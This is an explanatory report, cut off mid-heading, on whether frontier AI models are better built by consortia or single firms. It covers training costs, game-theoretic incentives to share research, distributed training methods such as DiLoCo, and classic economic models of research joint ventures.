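# Building frontier AI models by consortium or by a single firm: incentives, governance and competition law

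## What a model consortium is and what it is compared with

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best of them. They use single-firm development, meaning each company pays for its own models, trains them with its own staff and sells access to them without handing them over. In a consortium, several independent firms would jointly fund or build a model and share the result under agreed terms, while still competing in whatever else they sell.

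Consortia differ in what members contribute and what they receive. Members can pool money, compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used for training), training data, staff or research findings. Money is the easiest of these to count, and findings are the hardest because a firm can withhold its best idea without the other members knowing.

A consortium's main product is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Members may keep the weights among themselves or publish them, but if they publish, outsiders get the same file as paying members, so membership has to offer something extra. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Nathan Lambert suggests two benefits: a say in development, such as which sizes of model to build, and early access, so that members can prepare their own tools.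 A consortium could also sell access and divide the revenue. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) chose to publish the weights for its Nemotron Coalition, to which eight AI companies contribute data, evaluations and expertise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that published its training data and code along with the weights.

### Four arrangements that look similar

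A merger pools everything the firms have and ends their separate interests. When SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, the two companies came under one owner, who can move chips and staff between them at will. There is no agreement between them to police or withdraw from.

Under a cloud contract, an AI developer buys computing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments at $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft, based on a draft of the company's share prospectus. Google also develops rival models, so competitors do supply one another on a very large scale, but Anthropic still decides what to train. Under a licence, a customer pays to use a finished model. Outside investment need not give investors control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its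 Class N shares are primarily strategic business partners, and those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

A standards body agrees on rules and leaves its members to build the products. The World Wide Web Consortium is a standards body, despite its name. Companies use it to agree on how a browser should read the styling of a web page, then write competing browsers.

The arrangement most similar to a model consortium is an open release by one firm. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and anyone can now download them. Such a release gives users much of what an open consortium would. But a single firm pays for it and can stop, as Meta showed when it shifted its focus away from its open Llama models. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data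 that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Recipients therefore get the model but only part of the knowledge they would need to make the next one.

### What a frontier model costs to make and to run

A developer makes a model in two stages and then runs it for customers. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights using trillions of words of text until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but often responds badly to requests. Post-training turns it into a product. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, sets it tasks with checkable results and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Running the finished model for customers is called serving, and each time a customer sends a request, chips in a data centre compute the reply.

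The first two stages are a fixed cost, the same whether ten people use the finished model or a billion. Serving is a variable cost, since each request takes more chip time. If a developer spends *F* in total before launch and *c* to serve each request, then *q* requests cost *F* + *cq*, an average of *F*/*q* + *c* per request. This average falls as *q* grows, so a firm with many customers can afford a training bill that would bankrupt a small one.

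The same arithmetic makes a consortium attractive. If *n* firms split *F* equally, each pays *F*/*n* and still pays *c* for every request from its own customers. Training a relevant frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and Lambert expects many companies to be tempted by the chance to pay a tenth of that, or a fiftieth if enough of them join.

*F* is also much larger than the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. They used stock-market filings to estimate the share for two Chinese developers, at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The sample is only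 three firms and the error margins are wide, but in each case final runs account for a minority of the estimated spending. A consortium that shared only the cost of the final run would therefore leave most of *F* with whoever did the experiments.

Experiments are also the cost that a follower can partly avoid, by reading the leader's papers, listening to rumours or training on the leader's outputs. If followers do this on a large scale, they should spend a bigger share of their compute on final runs than the leader does. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so the size of the saving is still unclear.

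The sums have grown quickly since 2024. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Training and serving compete for the same chips, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours. It also reports that total spending keeps climbing even as each unit of computing gets cheaper, because use grows faster than the price falls. Splitting *F* does not reduce the spending driven by use.

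### The model to beat

The leading model in late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page gives the model 65 points, first among 74 comparable models. An average task in the suite takes the model 44 minutes and costs $26.54 at list prices. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

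Which model ranks first depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the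 first months of 2026.

Three months probably understates how far open models lag. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot practise on. The gap between the leader and Kimi, the best open model, grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi's weights were not yet out at the time, and the best model that people could download trailed by 26 points. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also shows a larger gap on private tests, at eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones. The lag also depends on the skill tested, and in hacking and cyberdefence it is six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these comparisons use models on public sale, and the leading firms may have reached the same scores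 earlier with models they had not released.

A consortium of followers would also start with far less money. Anthropic has about $131 billion and has committed to buy some $800 billion of compute, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms, which include several of the strongest publishers of open weights, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The leader would also keep improving its models while the consortium worked. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, so if a joint project needed a year to match today's best model, that model would have been superseded long before the project caught up.

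### Sharing and withholding as a game

Firms trailing the leader have an obvious reason to combine, but it is less clear that they would contribute anything valuable. Game theory helps explain why.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a research finding that the other lacks, and each must decide whether to share or withhold it before learning what the other has done. In this example, which uses invented numbers, receiving the rival's finding raises a firm's profit by 3, and sharing its own lowers its profit by 1 because the rival then competes harder. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs, or what each firm ends up with, for one pair of choices, with A's first and B's second.

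| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both withhold and get nothing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 2, but either could gain from there by switching to withholding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would do better if both kept silent.

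The result can change if the firms expect to exchange findings repeatedly. Suppose each firm shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the firm is impatient or the relationship may soon end. Sharing forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Withholding is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding when 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, or δ is at least 1/3. In general, the threshold is what a firm loses by giving a finding away divided by what it gains by receiving one.

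That condition is easy to meet, but the argument depends on others. Each firm must be able to detect when the other withholds research findings, which is difficult. The firms must also not know which round will be the last, because neither would have a reason to share in that round, and therefore neither would in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A firm that expects to pull decisively ahead within a year will put little weight on later rounds. Permanent withholding also remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes sharing possible but not certain.

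The table also treats the two firms as equals, which is wrong for a leader and a follower. Suppose A is the leader and B's finding is worth only 0.5 to it. If both share, A ends up with −0.5, which is worse than staying out, and repeating the game won't persuade A to join unless B pays it the difference. Two followers, by contrast, may each be unable to afford a competitive model alone. A firm that withholds its part then gets no joint model to profit from, so each firm does best to share if the other does, and the only risk is that the other firm won't take part.

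### Could they, would they, may they

Whether a consortium can outperform a single firm depends on whether it could build a better model than the leading firm's, whether firms would join and stay, and whether they may lawfully do so. Such projects are called research joint ventures in competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree on.

A consortium of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have the best chance of building a better model than any of them has now, but its members would also have the most to lose by sharing and much to justify to a competition authority. A consortium of trailing firms would have a stronger motive to cooperate and probably an easier legal case, but it would start months behind with a fraction of the money.

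Lambert is similarly torn in the Interconnects essay. His instinct is that a consortium will fail, because training a model takes focus and one builder's vision of its purpose, while a joint project has to please everybody. He still thinks economic pressure will make a consortium inevitable. However, he has in mind one that steadily supplies open models near the frontier, which is easier than building a model better than the leader's.

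## What pooling compute, data, staff and findings adds

Three trailing firms that work separately each pay for a pretraining run on much the same public text and end up with similar models. They could train one such model together and save two-thirds of the total cost, but they would still be behind the leader. To overtake it, they would have to spend the savings on a larger run or more experiments, and gain more from the added scale than they lost to coordination.

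### Compute and the break-even condition

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and expects it to reach several billion within a few years. Lambert estimates that it has already reached the billions. The essay also reports that American technology giants announced more than $300 billion of AI investment for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion and estimates that the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Enough chips for a large consortium therefore exist, but most of them belong to others and are used for other work. The leaders are also adding compute faster than the rest of the world. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute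 grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

How much compute would the followers need? Suppose the pace of research rises with compute, but with diminishing returns, so that a leader with compute *L* advances at a pace proportional to Lᵉ. The exponent *e*, the returns to compute, lies between 0 and 1. A consortium with total compute *K* advances at *c* · Kᵉ, where *c* now stands for the efficiency left after coordination losses (it has nothing to do with the cost of serving a request). The consortium is faster when

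*c* · Kᵉ > Lᵉ, or equivalently *c* > (L/K)ᵉ.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competition between AI developers, assumes that *e* is 1/2, so a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Under that assumption, three followers with half the leader's compute each would together have 1.5 times as much as the leader, but they would be faster only if *c*, the share of their efficiency they keep when they pool, were above about 0.82. If they lost a fifth of their efficiency to meetings, incompatible software and disputes over what to build, they would be slower than the leader.

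The table gives the lowest *c* at which a consortium of such followers keeps pace, for different numbers of members and different returns to compute.

| Members, each with half the leader's compute | *e* = 1/4 | *e* = 1/2 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Low returns to compute hurt the consortium because extra compute is its only advantage in this calculation. With *c* at 0.7, it needs about twice the leader's compute to match the leader when *e* is 1/2, and more than four times as much when *e* is 1/4.

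Adding members may help only a little, because *c* probably falls as the group grows. If each member after the first reduces the project's efficiency by a tenth and *e* is 1/2, three followers move at 0.99 times the leader's pace and five at 1.04 times. A sixth member slows the project down again. With these invented numbers, no consortium of any size gets more than 4% ahead of the leader.

Followers do benefit from having fewer customers compete for their chips. Only the compute a firm puts into research matters here, and Gan assumes that racing developers put in half. If the three followers put in three-quarters while the leader stayed at half, their combined research compute would rise from 1.5 to 2.25 times the leader's, and a *c* of 0.67 would be enough.

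A consortium that moves faster than the leader still needs time to catch up. If it starts *d* months behind and moves *r* times as fast, it draws level after *d*/(*r* − 1) months. Three followers with no coordination losses would need 13 months to make up a three-month lag, which is roughly the lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With *c* at 0.9, they would need 29 months. The lag behind the leader's best internal model is longer than the lag behind its best product. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in December, lists the company's models by score on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, scores 179.4. Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 181.8 in September and another that scored 186.3 in November.

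A better model can also speed up research on its successor. In Gan's calibration, research is ten times as productive with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with one that only automates machine-learning engineering. A consortium that trailed the leader by a tenth of the distance between those levels would do research about 21% less productively with the same compute. That loss would exceed what the three followers gain by pooling their chips, so no value of *c* would be high enough. Gan's scale describes a future takeoff, and the factor of ten was chosen for illustration, but an effect in this direction would put anyone starting late at a disadvantage.

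### Training one model in several firms' data centres

The members' chips are in different buildings, often in different countries. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. All the groups then average their results before starting the next step. According to *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), this constant exchange is why developers normally train a large model in one data centre. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, a single exchange means sending 16 trillion bits. That takes 53 minutes over a 5-gigabit-per-second internet link, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

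DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site gets a copy of the model and trains it alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data. It then sends only the difference between its starting and ending weights. A central program averages these differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version back. The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of after every step, which cuts traffic by a factor of *H*. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged update only approximates what joint training would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between reducing communication and preserving aggregation quality.

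Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the peak load on the link and the time lost to slow or failed sites. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights a fragment at a time and compresses each value to 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version in which the central program updates the model as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported, so the others don't have to wait for the slowest. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and a site that fails picks up the missed updates when it returns. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a conventional run that could shrink to exclude failed chips did useful work 40% of the time. Splitting the same chips into 16 groups raised that to 86%. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the resulting models performed about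 as well as conventionally trained ones. In one of these experiments, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The same guide notes that sites with different generations of chips can take part, which would matter to firms that bought their hardware separately.

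An older test gives a rough figure for the efficiency lost. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four nodes that communicated every 125 steps. A commenter under the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* calculates that this run needed 20% more compute to match training on a single cluster. With *e* at 1/2, a 20% penalty on all compute would put *c* at about 0.91, still above the threshold of 0.82. In practice the penalty would apply to only a small part of the compute, because each member can run its experiments on its own hardware. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took under a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a 20% penalty on those runs alone would waste less than 2% of the total.

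Nobody has shown that this holds at the frontier. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the largest distributed runs had about 10 to 30 billion parameters until mid-2025, when it reported one above 100 billion. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, a blog post by the company behind that run, gives the model's size as 107 billion parameters and compares it with Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026 that anyone can download. Parameter counts overstate the scale of these projects, because a large model trained briefly uses relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models from three leading groups in the field had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

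Most of those groups rely on ordinary internet connections, but large firms can pay for better ones. Reddy simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that one wavelength of light could carry about 158 billion weight updates a second at 5 bits each. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would need about six seconds per exchange. Reddy took the 5-bit requirement from a toy model with 22,000 weights, and the only language model the study trained from scratch was far from finished, so a frontier model might need more precision late in training. There is some large-scale precedent within one company. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though how many and how far apart is unclear.

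A consortium can also choose which work to spread out. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, a model's attempts at different tasks don't depend on one another, so separate sites can produce them with little communication. The same goes for synthetic training data. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects such work to take up much of the compute in a very large project. In *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center Network*, Miller (2026) thinks distributed compute will supplement the biggest clusters without replacing them, because the most tightly coupled training still needs huge purpose-built sites. This division of work would suit a consortium with one large shared site and several smaller ones. But if the consortium uses DiLoCo, every participating site holds a full copy of the weights, so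 members who pool chips this way also give each other the model.

### Data

Firms working apart collect the same web pages, remove the same duplicates and pay for many of the same archives. A consortium needs to do this only once, but it gains less new text than the members' totals suggest. If three firms each have 10 trillion words, of which 8 trillion are the same public text, together they have 14 trillion words of distinct text, not 30 trillion. The valuable data are those that only one firm holds, such as records of how customers use its products. Firms also have the most reason to guard these data, and may have promised their customers not to share them.

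Low-communication training partly avoids this problem, since each site can train on its own data and send only weight updates. The OECD essay describes France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol working on such methods so that data never leave the country. But members can't easily check each other's data for duplicates, errors or test answers that would inflate the model's scores.

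Knowing how to choose training data may be worth more than owning it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that users of the forum site Reddit had recommended. By 2025, curators were scraping the whole web and training software to predict which pages would improve a model. Much of the gain therefore came from methods of collecting and filtering data that one firm could teach another.

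The data and recipe improvements also worked largely independently. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the differences in test scores, which suggests that a consortium could combine one member's data with another's recipe without redesigning either. But the models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of a large modern run. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters less for big models, which have room for mediocre text. They also argue that the recipes mainly helped by keeping very large runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't show.

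### Findings against chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts doubt on the break-even condition's assumption that compute is decisive. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has dominated the growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

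The figures Kaplan published show how much models can improve after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index while o3 scored 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The reinforcement learning behind these gains also uses compute. But a consortium that pooled its chips for one enormous pretraining run and knew little about the later stage could end up with a model like GPT-4.5.

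The followers' extra compute can also be measured in months of software progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, having 1.5 times the leader's compute is worth 2.7 months of software progress. Estimates of the rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of threefold a year, and finds a reduction of 16 to 60 times a year for recent models when it counts whoever reaches a given level with the least compute. The same compute advantage is worth 4.4 months at the threefold rate and about five weeks at the sixtyfold rate.

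Another advantage of findings is that one firm can use them without taking them away from another. Suppose each of the three followers has discovered a different trick that cuts compute needs by a fifth. After an exchange, each has two new tricks, and if the savings multiply, its chips go 1.56 times as far. This is almost exactly the gain from three months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. So if the followers' three-month lag lies entirely in their methods, and better methods stretch research compute as much as training compute, the exchange brings them level with the leader in efficiency and the condition on *c* returns to 0.82. Without the exchange, the leader's better methods would outweigh the followers' extra chips even at a *c* of 1. If two of the three had found the same trick, the exchange would add less.

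Pooling findings also reduces duplicate experiments. Most experiments fail, and firms rarely publish their failures, so rivals repeat them. If each of *n* firms spends *R* on experiments and a share *s* of that goes to tests that every other firm also runs, pooling saves (*n* − 1)*sR*. If three firms spend $1 billion each and 40% goes to such tests, pooling saves $800 million of the $3 billion total.

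Kaplan's article also gives the best argument for counting chips, which is that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The article's two claims are compatible if compute produces the findings. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecasts on such a link, with investment in compute contributing to algorithmic progress. On this view, a consortium should focus more on running many more experiments than on assembling one record-breaking run. Experiments also suit a consortium because they are easy to divide among sites.

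Findings are the hardest of these resources to pool, because firms can withhold them unnoticed and know what they are worth to rivals. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A consortium would ask its members to share this kind of information.

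### Staff

Researchers at rival firms write similar training software, look for similar faults and build similar tests. A joint team could do each job once, and its members would share knowledge that written findings leave out, such as which warning signs during a training run are harmless.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, pooling compute alone may not be enough to match the leader. If the three followers gave all their compute to one member's team, which is half the size of the leader's team, the project would advance at only 0.82 times the leader's pace, even with no coordination losses. If they also pooled their teams, which are all the same size, it would advance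 at 1.5 times the leader's pace and could lose up to a third of its efficiency without falling behind the leader.

Merging three firms' teams into one might well lose a lot. Three separate teams of 50 contain 3,675 pairs of colleagues who may need to talk to each other, while one team of 150 contains 11,175. The members' engineers would also bring different software and habits, and have different employers to return to. Merging also reduces the variety of approaches. If three firms each have an independent 30% chance of picking the right approach to a problem, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. To match that, a joint team that commits to a single approach must be more than twice as likely as each firm to pick the right one. It could test several approaches side by side, but it would then save less.

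Labour in Tadepalli's formula also includes work done by AI. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, though Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the company's growing research compute. Even at the lower figure, the leader's own unreleased model now does part of its research work, and followers can't match that by pooling their staff.

### What a single large firm already has

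Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find significant economies of scale and scope in making large AI models, and expect them to push the market towards concentration. With economies of scale, average cost falls as output grows, and with economies of scope, one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Smaller firms can get these savings through a consortium, but a big firm already has them.

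If a model costs $3 billion to train, a leader that answers 100 billion requests with it pays 3 cents per request for training, while a follower that answers 20 billion pays 15 cents. Three such followers sharing one model pay 5 cents per request, a third of what each would pay alone but still more than the leader pays. Sharing the bill closes the gap only if the members together answer as many requests as the leader.

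Economies of scope work in a similar way. Anthropic put four models of different sizes, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, through the same round of post-training. 机器之心 reports that the company has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks its models learn from. The cost of building an environment is spread over every model that trains in it. A large company can also merge its own duplicated teams without negotiating with a competitor. Google, for example, combined its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, as Korinek and Vipra recount.

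A large firm also does not need partners to get enough chips for one training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations or about that, so the site could complete four or five runs of 10²⁶ operations a month. Each would be larger than most of the runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models.

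These advantages haven't always protected the leader. Korinek and Vipra count 16 developers that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024, and note that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The spending required has grown since then, which strengthens the case for followers to share it. For firms already at the top, the gains from pooling would be more expensive. On Gan's assumption about returns, three equal leaders who pooled all their compute would advance 1.7 times as fast as one of them alone, before any coordination losses, while using three times the compute.

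## How sharing findings changes what each firm spends on research

Pooling findings adds less if the members respond by doing less research. A firm that will receive its partners' findings can cut its own budget and wait for theirs, and it gains less from a discovery that also strengthens its competitors. But firms that set their budgets together may spend more than they would alone, because they count what each discovery is worth to all of them. Economists have modelled these opposing effects since the 1980s, and in their models the outcome depends mostly on how much research already leaks between the firms.

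### A model with two firms and two stages

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, who had in mind projects such as Japan's VLSI chip consortium. Two firms sell the same product. They choose how much research to do and then, knowing each other's choice, how much to produce. If they produce *Q* units between them, the price is *a* − *bQ*, so it falls as output rises. Firm *i*'s cost for each unit is

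A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

where A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the firm's own research and xⱼ is its rival's. The spillover β is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches the other without payment. At β = 0 nothing leaks, and at β = 1 a discovery helps both firms equally. Research costs γxᵢ²/2, so each extra unit of it costs more than the last. An AI developer's unit cost could be the cost of answering a request at a given quality, which better methods reduce.

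To solve the model, start with the second stage. Once the research is done, each firm picks the output that earns it the most given what the other produces. Firm *i* then makes

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

and earns a profit of bqᵢ² − γxᵢ²/2. The factor 2β − 1 measures what the rival's research does to firm *i*. One unit of that research cuts the rival's cost by 1, which makes it a tougher competitor and lowers firm *i*'s output by 1/3b. It also cuts firm *i*'s own cost by β, which raises its output by 2β/3b. The two effects cancel when β is exactly 1/2. If β is lower, one firm's research hurts the other, and if β is higher, it helps.

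Now go back to the first stage. A firm choosing alone adds research until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when γx = ⅔(2 − β)q. It ignores the effect on its rival. Firms choosing jointly include that effect, so they add 2β − 1 to 2 − β and get γx = ⅔(1 + β)q. Since the firms are identical, q equals [(a − A) + (1 + β)x]/3b in both cases, and substituting this gives the amount of research each firm does:

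Separate choice: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint choice: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second is larger only if 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, if β is above 1/2. The table shows both for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate choice | Research per firm, joint choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 |

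When few findings leak, research is largely a way to take customers from the other firm, so much of one firm's gain is the other's loss. Firms that set their budgets together recognize that this part of their spending cancels out, and at β = 0.2 they do 40% less research than firms choosing alone. When many findings leak, a firm choosing alone holds back because its rival gets most of the benefit for free. Firms choosing together count that benefit, and at β = 0.8 they do 78% more research.

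Whether firms choose their research jointly or separately, they do less than would be best for society as a whole, including customers. Joint choice comes closer to that ideal when spillovers are large, and separate choice comes closer when they are small. The 1988 article also considered firms that cooperate on both research and output. Because of a reversed inequality, it ranked these firms closest to the ideal amount of research when spillovers are small. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the ranking to put firms that choose separately closest.

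The threshold of 1/2 applies to two firms with identical products. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) extended the model to any number of firms and to products that differ. The threshold becomes θ/2 for any number of firms, where θ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At θ = 0.6, joint choice raises research if the spillover is above 0.3. AI developers with different specialities would therefore have more reason to expand research together than developers selling near-identical chatbots. The threshold is higher if the firms compete on price instead of quantity.

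### Sharing results without sharing budgets

In the table, the firms that choose jointly agree only on how much research to do, without exchanging findings, so β stays the same. A consortium would normally exchange findings too. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated the two kinds of agreement separately. Firms can share results while each sets its own budget, coordinate budgets without sharing results, or do both.

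The table applies the formulas above to all the combinations, assuming full sharing raises β from 0.2 to 1. In each cell, the first number is how much research each firm does and the second is how far its unit cost falls, including the effect of findings it receives from the other firm.

| | Separate budgets | Joint budgets |
|---|---|---|
| **Results kept private (β = 0.2)** | 2.63; cost falls by 3.16 | 1.59; cost falls by 1.90 |
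| **Results shared (β = 1)** | 1.43; cost falls by 2.86 | 4.00; cost falls by 8.00 |

When two firms share results but set their research budgets separately, each cuts its research by almost half. A discovery helps the rival as much as the firm that made it, so it wins no customers from the rival, and each firm can rely on the other's work. Although each firm benefits fully from both firms' discoveries, its production costs fall by less than when they kept their findings private. Kamien and colleagues found the same in their own model, where such an agreement reduces technological improvement and raises prices.

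Firms might sign an agreement to share findings anyway. In this example, each firm's profit rises from 12.3 to 16.3 because it saves far more on research than it loses in sales. So AI developers' desire to exchange findings would not show that the exchange leads to better models.

Setting research budgets jointly and sharing findings gives by far the best result in the table. Joint budgets remove the reason to hold back on research spending, and sharing lets both firms benefit from every unit of research. Kamien and colleagues also found that combining the two gives the highest total benefit to customers and firms when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

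These results depend partly on the model. Yang (2019), in *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D*, analysed two firms whose research improves their products instead of cutting costs, which is closer to what AI developers do. Sharing results and setting a joint budget again gives the most research and the best products. Among firms that share their results, a joint budget quadruples spending but raises quality by only about 41%, because quality in this model rises with the fourth root of spending. Contrary to Kamien and colleagues, however, sharing results with separate budgets gives better products than keeping them private, because a firm's own research is worth more in Yang's model when the other firm's findings have already improved its product. The case for combining shared results with joint budgets is therefore stronger than the case against sharing results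 with separate budgets.

Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that splitting an industry-wide research venture into rival ones can lower prices in some circumstances, and that two is then the best number. In AI, that might mean two competing consortia.

### Splitting the research bill

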